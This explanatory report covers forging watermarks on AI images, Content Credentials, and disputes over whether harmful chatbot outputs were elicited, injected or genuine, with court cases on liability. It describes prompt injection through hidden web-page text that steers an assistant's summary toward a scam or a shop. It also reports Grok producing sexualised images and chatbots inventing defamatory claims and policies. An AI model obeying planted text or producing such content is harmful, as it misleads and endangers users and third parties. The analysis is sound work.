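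*Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the access that seven published forgery methods assume. All seven need watermarked images, and five use a model that works like the provider's. Three need unwatermarked images from the provider's model, which a provider that watermarks every image wouldn't release. None needs the watermark key, the provider's detector or access to the inner workings of the provider's model.

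Three experiments from 2026 measured how often such forgeries succeed. *Reject and Report* tested both kinds on Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model, with two watermarks without added protection. *CSGuard* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested new images against six watermarks. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added six watermarks to 100 existing photographs and varied the provider's model.

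| Experiment | What the forger made | The forger's model | Forgeries that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reject and Report* | New images | Same as the provider's | 92–97% |
| *Reject and Report* | New images | An older version | 69–87% |
| *Reject and Report* | Marked photographs | Either | 98–100% |
| Lai and colleagues | New images | The forger's own | 91–100% |
| Lee and colleagues | Marked photographs | Same as the provider's | 100% |
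| Lee and colleagues | Marked photographs | Different from the provider's | 0–100% |

Lenient detectors do not explain these rates. In *Reject and Report*, the detectors wrongly flagged at most one unmarked image in a million. Lee and colleagues allowed one in a million for two of their watermarks and one in a thousand for the other four. Their results are for the most computing effort they tried, and less effort gave lower rates.

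All of these tests used research watermarks on models that anyone can download. None used SynthID, so the rates don't measure how often someone could forge the watermark that Google or OpenAI puts on its pictures.

### Traces of a mismatched model

A forger who doesn't have the provider's model recovers the noise less accurately. Lee and colleagues put a lower limit on the error:

$$\text{error} \ge e + \sigma^2 \cdot 4^{-(R - L)}.$$

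Here $R$ is the amount of information the forger can extract from the image, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The error $e$ comes from the difference between the two models, and $L$ is the information lost because of it. As $R$ grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, but $e$ remains. So even a forger with unlimited computing power couldn't copy the noise perfectly, at least under the simplified statistics that the proof assumes.

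However, a forgery doesn't have to be perfect, because a watermark that survives compression has to tolerate some errors. For one of the watermarks, the average squared error was 0.53 when the forger and the provider used the same model. It rose to 1.51 when the provider used the newer Stable Diffusion 3, but 94% of the marked photographs still passed. Across all the mismatched models, 79% to 100% of forgeries passed for the two watermarks that store a string of bits in the noise. The other four draw a pattern in the noise's frequencies, and for some of these almost no forgeries passed.

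Lee and colleagues also used the error to detect forgeries. They compared the noise recovered from an image with the noise the provider started from, using one measure of overall direction and another of local structure. In many tests, each measure rated a random forged image as more suspicious than a random genuine one over 99% of the time. The figures were lowest when the provider and the forger both used Stable Diffusion 3, falling as low as 92% for direction and 80% for local structure.

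These measures did much worse when *Reject and Report* re-tested them on different watermarks, with a threshold meant to let 99.5% of clean genuine images through. When the forger had the provider's model, the direction measure caught only 20% to 34% of new images. It also flagged 96% to 98% of genuine images that had only been blurred. The local measure gave few false alarms but caught at most 29% of new images and 2% of marked photographs. The researchers who ran the re-test have a competing method, but their results are compatible with the earlier ones, because a measure can rank most pairs correctly and still miss most forgeries at a strict threshold.

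### Making the noise harder to copy

CSGuard, the method that Lai and colleagues propose, tries to stop a forger from recovering the noise at all. Partway through generation, the software multiplies the unfinished picture $z$ by a secret matrix $A$ and keeps the result, $y$. It then adjusts the picture at each later step so that

$$Az = y$$

still holds. The detector applies the same kind of constraint when it runs the process backwards. Without $A$, the backward run drifts away from the original noise.

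With CSGuard, 28% of forged images passed, compared with 91% to 100% for the six other watermarks. The detector still recognised every unedited genuine image, and generation took less than 1% longer. When forgers had a close approximation of the secret matrix, up to 37.5% of their images passed.

The 28% figure is imprecise. All the reported success rates are multiples of one in 32, which suggests that each test used only about 32 images. If so, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 45%. Even at 28%, someone who publishes ten forged images has a 96% chance that at least one passes, if each attempt is independent.

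Making the constraint stricter reduced forgery almost to zero, but the detector then stopped recognising genuine images too. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that CSGuard is vulnerable when the forger uses exactly the same model as the provider. They add a separate check for that case but describe it as a remedy after the fact. This weakness matters most for companies that release their models for download. A company that keeps its model private is better protected, as long as the model doesn't leak.

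### Tying the watermark to the picture

A copied watermark usually ends up on a picture of something else. *Reject and Report* uses this in a method called Tripwire-WM, which stores a short description of the picture inside the watermarked noise:

1. The software generates a draft image from the prompt.
2. It reduces the draft to a 128-bit fingerprint of what the picture shows.
3. It writes the fingerprint into a part of the starting noise that the watermark doesn't use, and generates the final image from that noise.
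4. The detector reads the fingerprint back and compares it with a new fingerprint of the image under test.

If someone copies the noise from a picture of a cat into a picture of a massacre, the stored fingerprint still describes a cat. A detector that compares the fingerprint with the image reports the image as forged, while an ordinary detector would accept it.

Even a genuine image won't match its draft exactly, so the detector gives more weight to the more stable bits. It adds up a score over all 128:

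$$S = \sum_j \begin{cases} \log 2(1-p_j) & \text{if bit } j \text{ agrees} \\ \log 2p_j & \text{if bit } j \text{ differs,} \end{cases}$$

where $p_j$ is how often bit $j$ differs between a draft and its final image. This is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If a bit differs in 10% of genuine cases and in half of unrelated ones, agreement is 1.8 times as likely for a genuine image (0.9 / 0.5), and a difference is only 0.2 times as likely (0.1 / 0.5). Real pictures have more in common than this assumes, so the researchers set the threshold using genuine images. About 1.4% of unrelated pairs still passed it.

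In tests with everyday captions, Tripwire-WM accepted at most 1.8% of new forged images, even when the forger had the provider's own model, and it accepted no photographs with forged watermarks. SemBind, an earlier watermark tied to content, accepted up to 46% of the new images and 55% of the photographs. With more elaborate prompts written by Stable Diffusion users, Tripwire-WM accepted 10% to 13% of new images.

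Tripwire-WM also reported most of the forgeries as such. When the forger had the provider's model, it raised an alert on 78% to 94% of new images and at least 98% of marked photographs. It accepted at least 99% of clean genuine images and raised an alert on 0.3% to 1%. Blurring and compression did not push the false alarms above 1%. (Using several keys, which helps against forgers who learn from many texts, doesn't stop someone who copies from a single image.)

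At a false-alert rate of 0.3% to 1%, a service that checks a million genuine images would get 3,000 to 10,000 false alerts. If forgeries are rare, most alerts will be false, so an alert justifies examining an image but doesn't prove an attack. The method makes that examination easier because the recovered watermark includes a serial number, which the provider can use to find the picture from which the forger copied it.

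The fingerprint describes what kind of thing a picture shows but doesn't identify individuals. An image can pass if a forger keeps the scene and swaps one person for another. This gap is serious because a fake picture of a particular politician may do more damage than one of an anonymous crowd.

The protection also depends on keeping the fingerprinting program secret. In a test where the forger had a copy, up to 83% of forged images passed. An extra check reduced this to zero, but the researchers did not try attacks designed to get around it. They also assume that the forger can't submit images to the detector, but Google and OpenAI let anyone check images. Generation took 6 seconds instead of 3 because the software makes every picture twice.

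### The dispute over SynthID

In April 2026, a software developer said he had reverse-engineered Google's SynthID image watermark and could remove it or insert it into other pictures. He said he had needed only 200 images from Gemini and no access to Google's systems, Weatherbed reported for The Verge in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?*

Google spokesperson Myriam Khan rejected the claim, saying it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks". Her statement doesn't address whether the tool can insert watermarks, which is what false attribution depends on. The word "systematically" also leaves open whether the tool works on some images.

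The developer's own account was more modest than the headline claim. He said he could not delete the watermark and had only disrupted the detector enough to make it fail. His published comparison showed an image before and after partial removal, which is not evidence that he could make an ordinary photograph pass as Google's.

Weatherbed had not tried the software, and the article reports no independent test. It concludes that SynthID did not appear to be so broken that unskilled people could download a tool and add or remove the watermark. That conclusion is reasonable given what was public, but it isn't based on measurements. A convincing test would need photographs with a known history, a sample large enough to estimate a success rate, and someone other than Google or the developer to run it.

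The claim about insertion was plausible in principle. According to the University of Maryland's *Watermarks Aren’t the Silver Bullet for AI Misinformation*, a team there had already inserted fake watermarks into images and caused false positives. Team member Soheil Feizi called the problem "theoretically impossible to be solved reliably". The newer defences don't refute that, since none stops every forgery, but they show that a provider can make forgery much less likely to succeed.

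### What a Content Credential guarantees

A copied watermark can pass on a new picture because the detector looks for a pattern that tolerates changes. With Content Credentials, by contrast, the tool that makes or edits a file writes a record of what it did, called a manifest, which includes a hash of the file (a short code calculated from its exact contents). The tool then signs the manifest with a key that belongs to the company or device, so the check fails if anyone later changes the picture or the record.

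*Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), sets out the steps of the check. The software confirms that the file has a signed manifest, that the signer's certificate is valid and on a list of trusted signers, and that the hash matches the file. Microsoft helped found the coalition behind the standard, so it has an interest in the system's success, but the report is frank about the system's weaknesses.

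A valid credential guarantees that the file and its record haven't changed since the signer signed them, but not that the record is true or that the picture shows a real event. OpenAI's signature on an image is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI's software handled that exact file, and nobody can move the signature to another picture. But anyone can remove the signature, and another tool can sign the file again with a new record.

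The guarantee also fails if someone steals the signing key. Young and colleagues describe a forger who takes a certificate from a device and uses it to sign an AI image as a camera photograph. Someone who stole an AI company's key could likewise sign any picture in the company's name. That should be harder, because AI companies can keep their keys in well-guarded data centres. Cameras that support the standard, which Nikon, Leica and Canon all sell, carry their keys with them. Young and colleagues conclude that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence records without a secure chip to protect the key.

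Once someone reports a theft, the managers of the trust list can remove the certificate. Until then, the false record passes every check. Removal may also cast doubt on genuine pictures signed with the same certificate. Version 2.3 of the standard adds security levels, so that a checker can distinguish a certificate on a poorly protected device from one in a data centre. This helps viewers only if the website that displays the picture shows them the security level.

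Ordinary photo metadata, such as the date a camera records, has no signature, and anyone can edit it. Young and colleagues worry that California's AI Transparency Act, which requires large platforms to show origin data starting in January 2027, could lead those platforms to display unsigned metadata alongside signed records. Viewers who don't know the difference might trust both equally.

### True records that mislead

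A credential can also do harm when nobody has stolen or falsified anything. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attack" for making a real picture seem synthetic, or a synthetic one seem real. In their main example, someone uses an AI tool to make a minor edit to a real photograph. The tool signs an accurate record that AI modified part of the image. A website then reduces the record to a label such as "AI-generated or modified", and viewers dismiss the whole photograph.

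Suppose a photograph shows a police officer beating a protester, and someone uses an AI company's tool to remove a piece of litter from the pavement. The edited file has a valid credential and a genuine watermark, but the tool generated only a patch of pavement. Anyone who says the company's AI made the scene is wrong, because the photograph recorded a real beating.

The damage depends on what the website leaves out. Young and colleagues recommend showing a thumbnail of the original photograph and marking the area that AI changed, so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters. They also want platforms to preserve the full record for anyone who wants to inspect it, but to show the public only high-confidence results.

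The fuller display would expose the litter trick to anyone who looked at it, but it wouldn't help people who see only a cropped screenshot of the label or whose platform has discarded the record. The scenarios are illustrations. Young and colleagues did not test how often viewers fall for them or whether the fuller display changes viewers' minds.

The same confusion can arise without an attacker. In October 2026, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that Google's public detector had described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI. The people who had posted the images denied this, and Google updated the tool after the investigation. Together, the five denials and the update suggest that the tool's results had been wrong or misleading, though a politician's denial is weak evidence on its own.

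The phrase "made or edited" covers both invented scenes and real photographs with small corrections, and it will soon apply to more real photographs. Apple's iPhone software now adds SynthID to pictures from its Image Playground app and to some photographs that users edit with AI, according to *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images* (Chawake, 2026). A SynthID match on an iPhone picture may therefore mean only that its owner used AI to make a small correction to a real photograph.

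### When rival companies share a watermark

Apple's decision also means that three competitors, Google, OpenAI and Apple, now use SynthID for images. This is convenient for the public because one detector can cover several companies. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reported in October that Google's site would "soon" work with Apple's models. But as more companies use SynthID, it becomes harder to tell from a match which of them was involved.

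The Content Credential names its signer, so reading it is the most direct way to tell OpenAI's pictures from Google's. If a screenshot has removed the credential, the checker can upload the picture to each company's own tool. OpenAI's tool looks for OpenAI's signals, so a match points to OpenAI. If only Google's tool finds a match, the picture could have come from Google or one of its partners, unless the result names the company.

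If someone generates an image with ChatGPT and then edits it with Gemini, both tools could watermark it, and either watermark might degrade. Even a correct watermark match therefore doesn't show which company's model produced the harmful part of the image.

In principle, the watermark itself could name the company. brand's *Spymarks, not Watermarks* (2026), an opinion piece critical of the technology, cites a Google paper in which one version of SynthID stores 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image. Eight bits could distinguish 256 companies. brand warns that the remaining bits could hold a user ID. That is possible, but a watermark's capacity doesn't show what any company stores in it.

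Naming a user would also create more room for error than naming a company. Cao and colleagues give the probability that an unmarked image matches at least one of $N$ identities by chance as

$$1 - (1 - f)^N,$$

where $f$ is the false positive rate for a single identity. At one in a million, checking five companies gives a total of about five in a million. Checking a thousand users gives about one in a thousand, and checking a million users gives 63%. A provider with that many users would need a much stricter threshold to avoid accusing innocent people.

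Companies that share a watermarking method also share its weaknesses. If each company has its own key, a watermark copied from a Google picture should still point to Google. But a forger who finds a flaw in the method may be able to use it against every company that has adopted the method. A public detector adds to the risk, as it does for text, so Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company makes its detector public.

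Linking the watermark to a stored credential would make a copied watermark easier to expose. In the system that Young and colleagues describe, the watermark contains a reference number that retrieves the original credential, even if someone has stripped the credential from the file. If someone copied the watermark from a cat picture onto a picture of a massacre, it would retrieve the cat picture's credential. The hash in that credential would not match the massacre picture, but a mismatch alone would not prove forgery, because compressing the cat picture would also change its hash. A thumbnail stored with the credential would let a person see that the two pictures are different.

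## Real outputs prompted or injected by someone else

Some harmful content carries a provider's genuine watermark and appears in the provider's log because its model generated the content. People then argue about whether the harmful part is due to the model, the person who wrote the prompt, or a third party whose text the model read.

It helps to ask who supplied the harmful content and whether someone using the product for its normal purposes would have seen it. The two answers sometimes support different conclusions about the provider's responsibility.

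| What happened | Kind | Who supplied the harmful content | Would an ordinary user meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain question about a medicine gets a dangerous dose | Ordinary use | The model | Yes |
| A user asks the chatbot to repeat an insult | Elicited output | The user | No |
| After thousands of tries, a user gets a stranger's home address | Elicited output | The model | Rarely |
| Hidden text on a web page puts a scam into the chatbot's summary | Injected output | Whoever hid the text | Yes, by asking about that page |

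Getting a model to repeat an insult the user dictated shows only that the model follows instructions. But extracting a real address shows that the model can reveal it, and the provider can't blame the user for that.

### The New York Times and the "hacking" allegation

In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. The complaint included more than a hundred examples of OpenAI's GPT-4 reproducing or closely summarising Times articles, many of them in Exhibit J.

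OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the New York Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". Its motion to dismiss, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), alleged that producing the "highly anomalous results" in Exhibit J had taken "tens of thousands of attempts" and deceptive prompts that exploited a bug. The New York Times' *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2024) called the hacking claim "as irrelevant as it is false". The newspaper said it had given GPT-4 the first few words or sentences of an article and let the model continue, and that it had needed to do so only because OpenAI does not disclose its training data.

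Both sides have a point. Few people type the opening of an old news story into a chatbot to see what comes next, and the prompting explains why the passage appeared. But if the prompt contained only the opening, the model supplied the rest, and it could hardly have reproduced long passages word for word without having trained on them. OpenAI itself called this a "bug", which is a fault in the product, and said it had committed to addressing it.

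OpenAI's figure makes the results look less anomalous than the company suggested. If a hundred examples took between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts, the paper succeeded between once in 100 tries and once in 1,000. At that rate, a casual user would rarely get such an output, but someone determined to copy articles could get one by trying repeatedly. The estimate assumes that OpenAI's allegation is accurate and that these attempts were the ones that produced the examples.

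In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein ruled that the publishers could proceed with their claim that OpenAI had contributed to copyright infringement by its users. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) quotes him as finding that the publishers' examples, together with widely publicised cases involving users, supported "a plausible inference of copyright infringement by third parties". He did not decide whether the Times had prompted the model fairly.

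Magistrate Judge Ona Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, she considered them relevant partly because OpenAI had accused the Times of manipulating evidence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 OpenAI asked Wang for the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J and for permission to question the consultant who had worked on it.

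By September 2026, both sides had much better evidence than Exhibit J about how often ChatGPT copies articles. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) summarises it in the company's favour:

| Who ran the test | What they did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Searched 20 million real conversations | 24 word-for-word copies |
| OpenAI's expert | Prompted models about 710 randomly chosen works, with over 68,000 outputs | No copies |
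| OpenAI's expert | Sent over 9,400 prompts designed to extract 19 works | 2.3% of the works' content, on average |
| Publishers' experts | Sent over 250 million prompts, using non-public models and special settings | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |

The search of real conversations is the most direct evidence about ordinary use. It found about one copy in 830,000 conversations, and the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates. The longest passages were 29 and 43 words, about a sentence or two. But OpenAI also states that more than a billion people use its models. If each of a billion people had one conversation, that rate would produce about 1,200 copied passages.

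In July 2026, the Times and the other publishers in the case (News Plaintiffs, 2026) accused OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations and replacing millions of those the publishers had requested. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026).

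A low rate could also reflect a filter against copying that OpenAI added. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs that predate the filter. If most of the 20 million conversations came after the filter, they reveal little about how ChatGPT behaved without it.

Both sides have asked Stein to decide the main issues without a trial. On 2 November, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that they were still waiting for his ruling. The hacking claim remains an allegation, and the copyright ruling may not resolve it, because the dispute now centres on whether training on the articles was lawful.

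### Robby Starbuck and the missing prompts

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google for defamation in Delaware in October 2025. He alleges that Google's AI invented accusations against him, including that he committed sexual assault and had a criminal record, and invented sources to support them. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

Google argues in its defence that Starbuck misused developer tools to induce hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model makes up. Particle.news' *Google Moves to Dismiss Robby Starbuck Defamation Suit Over AI Outputs* adds that, according to Google, the complaint doesn't disclose his prompts or identify anyone who believed the outputs. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell whether Starbuck supplied the accusation, for example by asking for a story in which he goes to prison, or the model made it up in response to a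 question like "Who is Robby Starbuck?" Google's objection is therefore a good criticism of the evidence, but it doesn't show that he induced anything.

Google's first public response does not fit well with the dates of the statements Starbuck is suing over. A spokesman said the issues mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, "that we addressed in 2023", PPC Land reported. The 22 statements in the suit all date from August to October 2025, according to the court's list.

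On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). At this stage, a Delaware court asks only whether a claim could possibly succeed, and it draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour. Her ruling therefore doesn't settle whether Starbuck's prompts induced the 22 statements. The case can now go to discovery, in which each side must disclose evidence to the other, and Google can ask for the prompts.

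Two of Starbuck's allegations could damage Google's defence more than his own screenshots because, if true, they show that other people saw the false statements without any prompting from him. He says that a woman asked him in 2025 about assault allegations that a Google AI tool had reported to her, and that another person believed, because of Google's AI, that Starbuck had taken part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. His lawyer has acknowledged that identifying the two people may be a problem later in the case.

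Another of Starbuck's allegations is much weaker. He says that Google's AI generated an admission that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disliked. Google objected that he wanted the court to distrust the AI's statements about him but believe its statements about itself. Google also asked the court to infer that "manipulative inputs" had produced the admission of bias. Adams would not assume this before discovery, and she let the allegation stand for now because nobody had yet established what information the AI could access. The exact user count proves little, since a model that can invent a criminal conviction could have made up the number too.

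### Confessions and company statements

Other people have also treated a chatbot's description of itself as inside information. On 20 March 2026, a screenshot of Claude's reply to the prompt "tell me your darkest secret" spread on X. The reply suggested, in poetic language, that training kills less compliant versions of Claude. NDTV's *Every Night They Kill Versions Of Me* noted that major news organisations had not verified the post, but variations of the prompt had reportedly produced similar replies.

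If those reports are right, the reply was not a one-off. Claude introduced the killing in response to a prompt that mentioned only a secret. The screenshot would then be fair evidence of what Claude writes when someone asks for a dark secret, but poor evidence of how Anthropic trains it. Because the prompt implies that a secret exists, the easiest way for a model to satisfy it is to make one up. The experts NDTV cites think the reply was probably a dramatic description of an ordinary training method, in which people's preferences determine which kinds of answer the model learns to give. NDTV still wrote in its headline that Claude "Reveals Its 'Darkest Secret'".

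In January 2026, several newsrooms mistook Grok's response to a user's prompt for a statement by its developer, xAI. Grok's account on X had posted a note that expressed deep regret for generating a sexualised image of two young girls and said xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Headlines from outlets including Reuters, Newsweek and CNBC reported an apology or a fix. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* called the note a "formal apology".

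Another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok generated a note dismissing the image as "just pixels". Anyone who treats the regretful note as xAI's position has no good reason to reject the defiant one. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* argues that a chatbot is incapable of remorse, but to decide whether either note was xAI's position, reporters only needed to check whether anyone at the company had approved it. On 2 January, Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that the company had been silent for days and had not posted the apology.

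The mistake probably helped xAI, because it suggested that the company had accepted fault and was fixing the problem. Techdirt cites a later review by WIRED, which counted at least 90 Grok images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes. The regretful note was poor evidence of what the company was doing, but Grok really had made the images at users' request.

### Text planted by a third party

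Suppose someone asks an assistant to summarise a shop's web page, where the owner has hidden text meant for AI systems. The summary then recommends the shop as if the recommendation were the assistant's own. If the log includes the request but not the page, a reviewer can't tell from it why the assistant recommended the shop.

Other people's text can change a chatbot's answers even without hidden instructions. In July 2025, xAI corrected a problem in which Grok gave "Hitler" as its surname. According to *15th July 2025* (Willison, 2025), xAI told Grok not to trust outside sources on the web and X for questions about its own identity, and to avoid searching there. It later extended the restriction to cases where a user asks for a search. The fix suggests that Grok had been repeating what other people had written about it.

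Willison's account mentions no hidden instructions, so this was not injected output in the strict sense. As with injected output, though, the harmful content came from a third party and reached people who did nothing to provoke it. The provider can fairly say that a stranger supplied the message, but it can't blame the user, and it has some control over how much its model relies on the material it reads.

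### Testing "the user made it say that"

As a defence for the provider, the argument has three premises:

1. The user wrote the prompt in order to get this output.
2. People who use the product normally would not get it.
3. A provider has to answer only for what people get in normal use.

The user's prompts can often show whether the first premise is true. It is true of the Grok apology and the Times's examples, but unproven in Starbuck's case. On its own, though, it excuses very little, because a plain question can get a dangerous answer regardless of what the user wanted.

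The second premise is about frequency, which a single screenshot can't establish. If a chatbot makes a threat once in 10,000 replies, someone who tries enough times will probably see one. If that person publishes only the successful attempt, under the headline "Chatbot threatens users", readers will badly overestimate the risk, and the provider can justifiably complain even though the screenshot is genuine.

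The third premise is the hardest to defend, because a single success is enough to cause some harms. A poisoner who wants instructions can keep trying, and instructions obtained on the thousandth attempt are as dangerous as those obtained on the first. Providers know this, so they hire people to attack their models before release. If such an output is easy to elicit, that is a safety failure whatever the user's motive.

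Companies don't always blame the user's prompt when they could. In February 2025, users shared screenshots in which Grok named Elon Musk and Donald Trump as deserving the death penalty. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's engineering chief, Igor Babuschkin, admitted to a "really terrible and bad failure" and announced that a fix was in place. At the time, Grok also had an "Unhinged Mode", which xAI said gave responses "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive". Although a user who turns on such a mode chooses to get offensive responses, the provider built the mode and offered it.

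The defence can therefore defeat the accusation "this chatbot tells people that Starbuck is a criminal" if the statement appeared only after he asked for it, but not "this chatbot can be made to give instructions for poisoning someone", because the accuser has already admitted the prompting.

### What a fair report should disclose

Most of these disputes would have been shorter if the people who published the outputs had also published how they got them. A fair report should include:

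- The full prompt, with the earlier conversation and any files or web pages the model read. The request for "a heartfelt apology note" would have changed the headlines about Grok.
- The system instructions, meaning the hidden text from the business that runs the product, as well as anything saved in the user's account. If the reporter can't see some of them, the report should mention that.
- The product, model version and date. Starbuck's complaint covers several Google products, and Adams's opinion refers to all of them as "Google AI", so her list doesn't show which one made each statement.
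- The settings. The publishers' experts used configurations that ordinary ChatGPT users don't have.
- The number of attempts, including failures and earlier versions of the prompt, and how the reporter chose which outputs to publish.

A short statement is often enough: "We asked the question 200 times in new conversations on 3 March, using the free app with its default settings, and four replies recommended the dangerous dose." That is a rate of 2%, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 5%. This tells a reader far more than a screenshot of one of the four replies. If the reporter tried twenty different questions and chose the one that worked best, the report should say so, because the 2% applies only to that question.

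Publishing everything is sometimes unsafe. A researcher who finds a prompt that reliably produces instructions for a weapon should give it to the provider or an independent reviewer in confidence. The public report can still explain that the prompt was specially designed, how many attempts it took, and who has checked it.

Providers that use the defence should meet the same standard. Google said it could not replicate many of Starbuck's prompts in its consumer products, according to Particle.news. That would be better evidence if Google also disclosed how many times it tried each prompt, on which model, and whether it had changed the model since Starbuck got his results. Google also said "many", not "all", so some of the prompts may have worked.

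## Who is liable when the source is disputed

Readers can leave open whether someone faked a chatbot's reply or steered the chatbot into it, but a judge who must decide whether the provider pays for the harm can't. Suppose a home cook gets botulism after storing garlic in oil at room temperature, and sues an AI company with a screenshot in which its chatbot recommends this. She has to establish four things:

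1. *Origin*: the company's model produced the advice.
2. *Duty*: the company owed her reasonable care and did not take it.
3. *Harm*: the advice caused her illness.
4. *Unbroken chain*: nobody else's act, such as an edit or a planted instruction, shifts responsibility away from the company.

Different kinds of lawsuit divide these steps differently. A defamation claim in Delaware has five elements, which Adams listed in her ruling on Robby Starbuck's suit against Google: a defamatory statement, its publication to a third party, a reference to the plaintiff, the third party's understanding that the statement is defamatory, and injury. The statement's origin falls under publication, because a company hasn't published a statement its software never generated.

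| Kind of false attribution | Step it attacks | Who else may be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Invented record | Origin | Whoever faked it |
| Another model under the provider's name | Origin | The business that switched models |
| Forged mark | Origin | The forger |
| Altered genuine output | Origin of the harmful statement, and the chain | Whoever altered it |
| Elicited output | Duty and the chain | The user |
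| Injected output | The chain | Whoever planted the instructions |
| Proofread or translated content | Duty and the chain | The original author |

If the plaintiff can't prove that the advice came from the provider's chatbot, the case against the provider is over. The other steps leave more to argue about. If the cook had asked for a plausible but deadly recipe for a crime novel, the provider could argue that it had no duty to warn her of a danger she already knew about. If the chatbot had copied the advice from hidden text on a recipe site, the provider could blame the site's owner. But courts generally hold a defendant responsible for another person's act if the defendant should have foreseen it, and AI companies know that strangers hide instructions in web pages.

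In an ordinary American civil case, the cook must prove that the company's model more likely than not produced the advice, just as she must prove the other steps. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she loses, and the company doesn't have to show who faked the screenshot. A company that sues someone for faking a screenshot has the same burden of proof and also loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

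A claimant can sometimes avoid having to identify the model by suing the business that offered the chatbot. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after its chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The passenger didn't need to know which company had built the model. A customer of a reseller that secretly swaps models could likewise sue the reseller.

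### What courts have decided about chatbot output

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and ChatGPT falsely wrote that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations* (Tedone, 2026) describes three independent grounds for the ruling: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had not shown any recoverable damages.

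The facts were unusually bad for Walters. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the journalist knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and that Walters conceded he had suffered no actual damage. The ruling is therefore of little help in cases where a reader believes a false accusation and acts on it.

The court's reasoning on duty could matter beyond this case. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it made things up. The court replied that this would make a company liable for every error, no matter how careful it had been. OpenAI's expert also testified that the company led the industry in trying to reduce such errors. Walters did not rebut this testimony, and the court gave it weight. Eric Goldman's blog points out that OpenAI largely sets the industry's standard, so it will nearly always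 meet it, while smaller companies may not.

On 28 May 2026, a Munich court reached a very different result and treated statements in Google's AI Overviews as Google's own. The overviews had linked two publishing companies to subscription scams, and the court granted the companies an interim injunction. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law normally makes a search engine liable for other people's pages only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court did not extend this protection to AI Overviews, because they generate new statements and people can use the internet without them.

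The searches in the Munich case were leading. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the first combined a publisher's name with the German word for "fraud scheme". Although a company might call the result an elicited output, the searcher supplied only a suspicion. The overview confirmed it and linked the publisher to other companies, though none of the cited pages did so. The court held Google responsible because Google alone controls the system that wrote those claims.

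The two courts also disagreed about warnings. In Georgia, OpenAI's disclaimers helped it win, partly because the journalist had seen them and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce false information. The Munich court considered people who read an overview casually, and held that an "AI-generated" label did not oblige them to check the text. Differences between the readers may explain the disagreement as much as differences in the law.

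The Munich ruling is not final. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google would appeal. A Frankfurt court had already accepted in 2025 that Google could be liable for a false overview, but it rejected the claim in that case because the overview was not false when read in full. Vetrugno also describes rulings against companies by courts in Hamburg, on personality rights, and in Hamm, on unfair competition. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could settle some of these questions nationwide.

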